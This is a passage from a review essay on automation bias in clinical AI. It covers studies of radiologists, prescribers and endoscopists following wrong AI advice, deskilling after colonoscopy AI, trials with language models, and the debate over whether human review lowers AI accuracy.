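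Suppose she therefore catches 80% of the less accurate assistant's errors and only 20% of the more accurate one's. In every 100 cases, 4 errors get past her with the less accurate assistant and 0.8 with the more accurate one. The more accurate assistant is still safer, but its accuracy might drop without her noticing, perhaps because the hospital starts to treat a different group of patients. If it fell to 90% and she still caught only 20% of the errors, 8 in every 100 cases would get past her, twice as many as with the assistant that was wrong in one case in 5.

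The catch rates are invented, but earlier research supports the direction of the effect. Lyell and colleagues cite work on monitoring tasks in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias. They warn that more accurate alerts may leave clinicians less able to detect the remaining failures.

### Ten right suggestions, then some wrong ones

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions from an assistant whose early suggestions were correct. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestion was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

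| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right and differed noticeably only when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, got fewer than half of those cases right. The inexperienced ones were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

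The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the good start, because all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions and no comparison group saw a worse record. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that average reading time fell over the session. The radiologists may have been checking less, but people also get faster as they learn a new program. The experiment also compared readings with wrong suggestions to readings with right ones, rather than to unaided readings, so the gap includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

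The radiologists also had some reason to defer to the system, because the researchers had in effect given them a misleading record. The system was right on 70% of the second set of mammograms, and an assistant with that accuracy would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. Anyone who saw it get the first ten right could sensibly conclude that it was more accurate than it was.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the study's AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. He concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening. The effect could be smaller in practice because mistakes matter there, or larger because an error may follow months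 of correct suggestions. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice.

### Prescribing alerts and electrocardiograms

A reputation for accuracy can also lead people to stop checking an assistant they have never used. In the prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues told the medical students that the alerts had proved highly accurate in testing but were occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them in the built-in drug reference, which they could open directly from each alert. Even so, the students followed most of the false alerts and missed more prescribing errors than they did without alerts. A pharmacist had rated one of the nine errors as potentially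 lethal and five as serious.

Some of these students probably opened the reference and followed the false alert anyway. In a third of the scenarios, the software was set to interrupt students while they were looking at drug information. When the alerts were incorrect, 116 of the 120 students triggered the interruption, so they must have opened the reference. Yet 69 of them (59.5%) withheld the safe drug. They may have looked up a different drug or only glanced at the page, so this is weaker evidence of "looking but not seeing" than the earlier laboratory studies provide.

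The same experiment shows why a hospital might accept some complacency. Students missed 8.3% of the dangerous prescriptions with correct alerts, 77.8% with incorrect alerts, and 49.1% without alerts. If they had responded in the same way however often the system failed, it could have failed in up to 59% of scenarios before they missed more of these prescriptions than they did unaided. If it had failed in 1% of scenarios, they would have missed about 9%. This calculation leaves out the safe drugs they would withhold because of false alerts. It also assumes that missing alerts caused all the extra misses, but each faulty scenario also contained a false alert, and a student who had just removed one drug may have thought the problem was solved.

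Many electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, also print a diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of cases from patient care in which the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. They presumably rejected it in the rest, a much better result than in the two simulations. This may be because doctors can compare the diagnosis with the tracing itself, which takes less effort than looking up a drug. A quarter is still a lot for an error that can put patients on blood thinners they don't need.

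### Cancers that the AI did not mark

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 *Radiology* study in which Yan Chen and others tested a commercial AI product and tracked where readers looked. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

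The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the breast was normal, although their eye movements changed only a little. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Both differences were statistically significant but look too small to explain the large fall in detection. The readers may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them, though these averages can't confirm that.

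False marks did much less harm. On normal mammograms that the AI had marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear in 39% of cases with the AI and 21% without it. This seems to contradict the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists often followed suggestions that were too high. The form of the advice may explain the difference, because a mark shows the reader where to check, whereas a suggested category gives a conclusion for the whole mammogram. The marks also carried scores, and the highest on one normal mammogram was only 35 out of 100, which may have reassured readers.

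The study can't show how many cancers a screening service would miss, because it had ten readers and almost half of the AI's outputs in the test set were wrong. All ten readers also used the AI in the second round, so the AI was not the only difference between the two rounds.

### Workload, time pressure and experience

A busy user has more to gain from skipping a check. If the nurse in the earlier example is short of time and skips every check for a day, there is an 82% chance that the more accurate assistant made no errors that day. With the assistant that is wrong in one case in 5, the chance is about 1%. Time pressure and a good record therefore reinforce each other, which fits the account of complacency in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

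Lyell and colleagues did not find the expected effect of workload in the prescribing experiment. Their simple scenarios had three drugs and six pieces of clinical information, and their complex ones had eight drugs and seventeen pieces. They interrupted some of the simple scenarios with a dose calculation that required students to remember three facts. When the alerts were incorrect, students missed 79.2% of the dangerous prescriptions in simple scenarios, 79.3% in interrupted ones and 75.0% in complex ones.

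This result may reflect the design of the test more than the effect of workload. Students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions even in the simple scenarios, so the complex ones may not have been much harder. After an interruption, students could still see the half-finished prescription on the screen and tell where they were, whereas a doctor on a ward at the end of a night shift may have to remember several patients at once.

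An assistant can also add to the workload. In the eye-tracking study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Making the AI more sensitive so that it misses fewer cancers will probably also give readers more marks to check.

Inexperienced users seem to be more at risk, probably because they know less and so are less able to challenge the advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes an experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 in 30 readings as unremarkable without false marks, but only 7 in 30 with them. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, one or two individuals could account for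 much of the pattern. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did follow wrong suggestions, so experience offers some protection but can't be relied on.

### Credit carried from one task to another

A user may also trust an assistant with a good record on one task to do another that it does badly or not at all. In colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, some systems mark possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall) on the screen. Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025), in a letter to *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, point out that current systems do not warn doctors who withdraw the camera too quickly or leave part of the wall out of view. A doctor who has seen the system find many polyps could take an unmarked screen as a sign that the examination was thorough. The stroke patient makes the same mistake when she assumes that a tick for her hand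 also applies to her back.

The patients or equipment may also change while the task stays the same. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes an AI for eye scans that worked well on images from one scanner but not from another, until its developers added a step to make the images comparable. It also warns that a usually reliable system may confidently rate an unfamiliar case as low-risk, and a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives.

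A high overall success rate can hide a high error rate in unusual cases. Suppose an assistant handles 950 ordinary cases with 98% accuracy and 50 unusual ones with 60% accuracy. It gets 961 of the 1,000 right. A user who goes by the overall record expects an error in about 4% of cases, but the rate in the unusual ones is 40%. Those 50 cases contain 20 of the 39 errors, so a user who could recognise them and checked only those would find more than half of the errors by checking a twentieth of the cases.

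The experiments in this section each tested a single task, so they don't show how readily clinicians carry trust over from one task to another. Carrying trust over is probably riskier with language models, which will produce an answer to almost any question, and with movement-assessment systems that measure some movements better than others.

### Loss of skill

A user who has stopped checking can start again after a bad surprise, but only if they can still do the task without the assistant. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that doctors at four centres in Poland were losing this ability. The centres introduced an AI for polyp detection in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three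 months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that can turn into cancer). In examinations done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the fall seems to have been mainly in less advanced adenomas.

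Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors start looking for the AI's marks instead of polyps.

But the study was observational, and the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons not reflected in their age, sex or symptoms, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge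 that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The results with the AI switched on support this doubt. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A randomised trial of the same device had found a relative increase in detection of about 20%, so the expected rate would be about 34% if the patients were similar and the doctors were as skilled as before. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less attentive even with the AI on.

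The short period also makes a true loss of skill less likely. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for other reasons, but the same reasoning applies to erosion by AI. A drop in attention on days without the AI seems more plausible, and might be easier to reverse.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, advised caution before concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study's authors described it as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who leave some of the searching to the AI might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding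 which growths matter. This would be harmless only if they could still search for growths themselves when the AI was off or wrong.

Doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before the AI arrived. Afterwards it was 22.4% without the AI and 25.3% with it, so the AI seemed to improve detection even though both rates were lower than before. If the fall in unaided detection was real, some randomised trials have overestimated the benefit of AI.

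A larger prospective study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting drop in detection. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

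The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary effect would matter to a hospital that uses AI permanently and has to manage without it when the system fails. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but over three years ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

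The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Without it, the rate was 36.3%, but by then a larger share of the examinations came from doctors who had found more polyps from the start. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This comparison did not adjust for differences in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss. Within these limits, it suggests that the AI helped the doctors find more polyps while they used it but did not improve their ability to find them on their own.

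## How a wrong suggestion changes a clinician's decision

Suppose the stroke patient goes to an emergency department with her swollen calf and breathlessness. The doctor suspects a blood clot that has travelled from the leg to the lung. She then opens the chest X-ray, where an assistant suggests pneumonia and points to a faint shadow at the base of the right lung. The doctor agrees that the shadow could be an infection and notices that the patient's temperature is slightly raised. She prescribes antibiotics and doesn't order the scan that would have shown the clot.

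The doctor formed a first view, received the software's suggestion, looked for evidence that fitted it, found some, and gave a final answer that seemed to be her own. She did not decide at any point to trust the software over herself.

### From the first view to the final answer

The search for support is the easiest step to overlook because it feels like checking. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis and a description of the findings behind it. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong, but the researchers had written plausible findings to support them, so physicians who looked for support for a wrong diagnosis already had some in the description. Wrong suggestions were particularly damaging on two X-rays that required physicians to check behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where readers often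 miss abnormalities.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice led physicians to settle on a diagnosis and then look for features consistent with it. They inferred this from the physicians' answers and did not observe the search. In the eye-tracking study of mammograms, readers' gaze hardly changed when the AI missed a cancer, so some errors may arise when clinicians interpret what they see rather than when they choose where to look.

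Clinicians' accounts also suggest that an AI can change their answers in more than one way. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who feels surer only because they trust the AI has no new evidence from the patient, unlike one who goes back to the image and sees a missed finding.

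Many clinicians seem to have some doubt by the time they give their final answer. The physicians in the X-ray experiment often followed wrong advice, but they were less confident in their diagnosis when it was wrong than when it was right. The emergency doctor might likewise feel uneasy about the swollen calf and still prescribe the antibiotics.

### Deference and anchoring

The doctor may have deferred to the software's suggestion because she believed the software was good at reading X-rays. But people also cling to information they receive early, whatever its source, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

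Anchoring, which means staying fixed on an initial diagnosis despite conflicting information, can happen without an automated assistant. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes radiologists who anchor, often because they rely too much on an earlier report. In one of its cases, a radiologist in 2015 judged some calcium deposits in a 43-year-old woman's breast to be benign. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that they had slowly increased and looked suspicious. An MRI scan showed a mass in the area previously considered stable, and a biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. A single case can't show how much the first report delayed the diagnosis, but it illustrates the risk.

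If clinicians follow wrong advice because they defer to machines in particular, they should follow the same advice less often when they think a colleague gave it. If they follow it because they anchor on whatever diagnosis comes first, they should be much less likely to follow it once they have made their own.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and others in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the suggestions one category away from the AI's original output. When radiologists saw the altered suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own reading first, they switched from a correct answer to the altered suggestion in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

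Committing to an answer first seems to have given these radiologists little protection. The benefit may be even smaller than the gap between the figures, since the 36.1% could include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, whereas every case in the 33.9% began with a right answer. The researchers call the second effect anchoring-related, but anchoring usually means sticking to a first answer, and these radiologists gave theirs up. That looks more like taking advice from a source they believed to be competent. The experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, because it had six readers at one centre and an error rate far above that of a deployed system.

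### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group used the AI.

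Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded whether the top diagnosis in each answer was correct.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
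| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the whole difference came from the flawed ones. If the two sets of cases were also equally hard, then based on the unadjusted figures, physicians with flawed advice would have named the correct top diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Some of the physicians with flawed advice hadn't consulted the AI, so the gap was probably wider among those who had.

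The comparison group received error-free advice, and no group worked unaided. The gap between the groups therefore combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice, and these two effects mean different things for patients.

Suppose the physicians would have diagnosed the three cases with wrong advice correctly 80% of the time without AI. The advice then lowered their accuracy by about 18 percentage points. If they would have been right only 62% of the time, the advice didn't lower their accuracy, and they only missed out on the help that the others received. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it doesn't show how often the physicians gave up a correct diagnosis or whether they would have been better off without ChatGPT.

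According to the trial's registration, reproduced by Veeva, a larger difference in scores between the groups indicates stronger automation bias. But the difference would also grow if the unaltered advice became more useful, even if physicians followed the wrong advice no more often. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training reduced the effect, only that 20 hours of training did not remove it. The team later tested a behavioural nudge as a further safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

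### Wrong advice compared with no advice

An earlier and larger trial did measure how well clinicians performed without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

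The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, and then six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians saw explanations with the predictions, but the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The clinicians who saw no explanations performed as follows.

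| Condition | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5) |

The biased model therefore made clinicians less accurate than they were alone. Their accuracy was 14.2 points lower with the biased model than with the standard one, and about four-fifths of that gap was harm. The researchers could work out that share because they also measured clinicians' accuracy without a model, whereas Qazi and colleagues compared only two kinds of advice. The proportion can't be applied to the Pakistani trial, because ChatGPT's unaltered advice may have helped much more than this standard model did.

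At these rates, the average clinician would do worse with the AI than without it only if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased. But a biased model makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others. Rohan Khera and others point out in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, that deferring to a model may benefit the patients for whom it works well and harm the rest. A hospital could see better results overall while one group of patients got consistently worse care.

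Other studies give figures that sound much less alarming. A study cited in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* found that clinicians abandoned correct decisions for wrong computer advice in 6% of cases. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of 7%, although the experts' overall performance improved with the AI. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

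A low rate counted over all cases may only mean that wrong advice was rare. In Pesapane's study, radiologists abandoned a right answer in about a third of the cases with altered advice. If an assistant were wrong in one case in five, the same behaviour would give a rate of just under 7% of all cases.

### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from a human does the same harm, and that uniform scepticism towards AI is the wrong remedy. The trial by Qazi and colleagues did not test the first claim, because it compared right advice with wrong advice and all of it came from ChatGPT. The result might have been the same if the physicians had believed that a senior colleague wrote the advice, in which case "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the problem.

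The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues directly tests how wrong advice changes a clinician's decision. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. They described both sources as performing as well as experts.

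Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI or to Dr Johnson, and the label made no significant difference in either group. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it about as often. This is another case in which questionnaire ratings failed to predict reliance. The result also counts against deference to machines as the main explanation for following wrong advice, since these physicians accepted the same mistakes from Dr Johnson.

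The label on the advice may still have an effect. In the published regression results, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.4 times as high with the human label in both groups, but the uncertainty around that estimate includes both no difference and roughly a doubling. Opinions of AI also vary between studies. In the follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice higher when they thought it came from an AI. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it can't show whether people are more likely to follow wrong advice from an AI or from a human.

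Using identical labels on identical text also leaves out much of what makes a colleague different from software. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, by the team behind the first experiment, notes that physicians usually ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, and can discuss the answer. If the emergency doctor asked a radiologist about the shadow, the doctor might mention the swollen calf, which might lead the radiologist to think of a clot. Software that reads only the X-ray would not have that information. A colleague's mistake also usually affects only that colleague's patients, whereas a flaw in a widely used model could mislead doctors in many hospitals about the same kind of patient.

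Wrong advice from a person can do the same harm in a single decision as wrong advice from a machine, but a machine may give it more often and to more people. This is a reason to watch the machine's errors closely, but it doesn't mean clinicians should doubt everything the machine suggests.

### The cost of uniform scepticism

A clinician who becomes more sceptical will reject more wrong advice and more right advice. Whether this helps depends on how common each is. Write p for the share of advice that is right, u for the share of right advice that the clinician rejects (the under-reliance rate), and c for the share of wrong advice that the clinician replaces with a right answer. For a question with one right answer, the final accuracy is:

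Accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)c

Extra scepticism reduces total errors only if the rise in c, the rate at which clinicians reject wrong advice, is more than p ÷ (1 − p) times the rise in u, the rate at which they reject right advice. Here p is the share of advice that is right. If 75% of the advice is right, c must rise more than three times as much as u. If 95% is right, it must rise more than 19 times as much. These thresholds treat all errors as equally serious, but a clinician might reasonably accept several needless scans to avoid missing one clot.

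The X-ray experiment allows a rough estimate of how well physicians could tell right advice from wrong. Each physician received exactly two wrong suggestions. Among the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both, 28.3% rejected both, and the rest accepted one, so the group accepted about 50% of the wrong advice. By the same calculation, the other physicians accepted about 62%. Radiologists performed 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the others 38% better. If these are percentage points, as the regression results suggest, radiologists rejected about 10% of the right advice and the others about 25%.

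| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 62% | 25% | 66% |
| Accepting all the advice | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The less specialised physicians accepted more of the wrong suggestions and rejected more of the right ones. A general warning to distrust the advice might have helped them reject some of the wrong suggestions, but they were already rejecting a quarter of the right ones. They would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. The radiologists scored higher than the advice alone. The scoring inflated both groups' results, because it counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct even if the physician's alternative was also wrong.

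These results support the second part of the objection. The radiologists differed from the others in their skill at telling good advice from bad, which is the discrimination that Guo and colleagues try to measure. Trusting all advice more, or all of it less, doesn't give clinicians that skill.

### When human review lowers accuracy

The last two rows of the table suggest that if a clinician's review makes the final answer worse, a hospital might get better results by leaving the clinician out. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August *JAMA* essay, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI will probably do better without a clinician on several tasks, including taking a history, diagnosis and managing chronic disease. They write that keeping humans in the loop to correct errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

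*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining humans and AI improved results where humans alone were better than the AI, but adding a human made performance significantly worse where the AI alone was better. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. It attributes this partly to loss of skill and partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate.

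Clinicians can follow advice too readily and also override advice that is right. The first problem is judged against the clinician working unaided, and the second against the AI working alone. A clinician who accepts wrong advice does no worse on that case than the AI would have done alone, so the pair can score below the AI only when the clinician overrides right advice. Accepting wrong advice can still put the pair below the unaided clinician, but only if the clinician gives up a right answer to do so. Both problems can occur in the same hospital, and the invented clinician who scored 78 with an assistant that would have scored 80 alone had both.

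*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a US trial in which correct advice went unused. The trial randomly gave some physicians access to a language model, while the others used conventional resources. According to Stanford HAI, the 50 physicians had median scores of about 76 with ChatGPT and 74 without it, while ChatGPT alone scored about 92. The scores partly reflected how fully people set out their reasoning, so the gap doesn't mean that physicians missed that many more diagnoses. The physicians also had to decide what to ask, so some of the shortfall may come from advice they never requested rather than advice they read and rejected.

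*How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* gives several reasons why physicians do not use diagnostic aids. They may not realise that a routine-looking case is difficult, they may think they make too few mistakes to need help, or they may worry about appearing less competent to patients and colleagues. Warnings about over-reliance would not address the first two reasons and could increase the worry about appearing less competent.

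Most of the evidence that AI can outperform doctors comes from simulated cases, as the *JAMA* essay acknowledges. Some of the comparisons it cites also put the doctors at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a test on real cases, reported in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model worked from text alone, whereas clinicians must also interpret images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Someone had to examine the stroke patient's leg before it could be described in text. Two of the essay's four authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI.

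Better diagnostic scores may not lead to better health, as the physician Sumant Ranji points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026). He describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. This result weakens the case for AI-aided physicians as much as the case for AI working alone, since clinicians were using the AI in that trial.

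John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is about people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. That may be true, but it doesn't address the claim about accuracy. AHRQ accepts part of that claim when it warns that human review assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which they aren't always.

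By the formula for final accuracy, as AI improves, clinicians can override less of its right advice before their review lowers accuracy. If the AI is right in 95% of cases and a clinician corrects 30% of its errors, those corrections add 1.5 right answers per 100 cases. Overriding more than about 1.6% of the right advice would outweigh that gain. On average, both groups of physicians in the X-ray experiment seem to have rejected right advice far more often than that.

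But the essay's argument applies when the AI is consistently better, and an AI that is better on average may not be better for some patients. The invented assistant in the previous section was right in 96% of cases overall but in only 60% of the unusual ones. In those cases, a clinician who corrects 30% of the errors can override up to 20% of the right advice before the review does more harm than good. However, the clinician would first need a way to recognise which cases are unusual.

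## Machine assessment in rehabilitation and how users misjudge it

The stroke patient's tablet doesn't track her back. A system that tracks the trunk may still assess it less accurately than the reach, and she may see only a single tick or score for both. She could therefore make the same mistake with better equipment.

### From camera to score

Many of these systems record the exercise with a camera and use software to estimate where the main joints are in each frame. From those positions, the software calculates features of the movement, such as the angle of the elbow. A classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) then turns the features into a score.

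*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) used a system of this kind. Its data came from 15 stroke survivors who lifted a hand to the mouth as if drinking, ten times with each arm. A depth camera estimated their joint positions, and software calculated elbow and shoulder angles and distances such as that between wrist and head. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then learned to reproduce an expert therapist's scores. Lee and Chew tested it on each patient after training it on the other 14.

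If one step of an automated assessment leaves something out, the later steps can't recover it. In *Rehabilitation Exercise Quality Assessment and Feedback Generation Using Large Language Models*, Tang, Abedi and colleagues (2025) worked from guidelines that list five faults in a side lunge, which concern the knee collapsing inwards, pelvic tilt, trunk angle, thigh angle, and the knee moving in front of the toes. Their software calculated only three features: the inward angle of the knee, the angle of the thigh and the stability of the pelvis. Someone whose only fault was the angle of their trunk could therefore get a verdict of "correct", unless the fault also changed one of those three features.

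Tang and colleagues gave the features to GPT-4o, a language model, along with a few labelled examples. The model classified each repetition as correct or incorrect and, when told to act as a physiotherapist, wrote advice for the patient. The researchers could check the classifications against existing labels, but they could only assess the advice informally because no public dataset included written feedback from experts. A patient would get equally fluent advice whether or not the classification behind it was right.

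One of their two datasets also contains only healthy people, who performed each exercise both correctly and incorrectly. A healthy person doing a bad squat may not move like someone with a weak leg, so good results on such data may not carry over to patients.

### Range of motion and compensation

Lee and Chew's system scored range of motion and compensation. Range of motion was how closely the patient reached the target position, in this case bringing the wrist to the mouth. Compensation was whether the patient used joints that the exercise doesn't need, for example by leaning the trunk sideways or backwards. By these definitions, a stroke patient who leans forward to reach the target has a good range of motion but is compensating.

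Ahmed and Rikakis (2026) explain in *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* that regaining control of an arm and compensating for its weakness have different prognoses and call for different therapy. A patient who gets better at compensating may score higher without controlling the arm any better.

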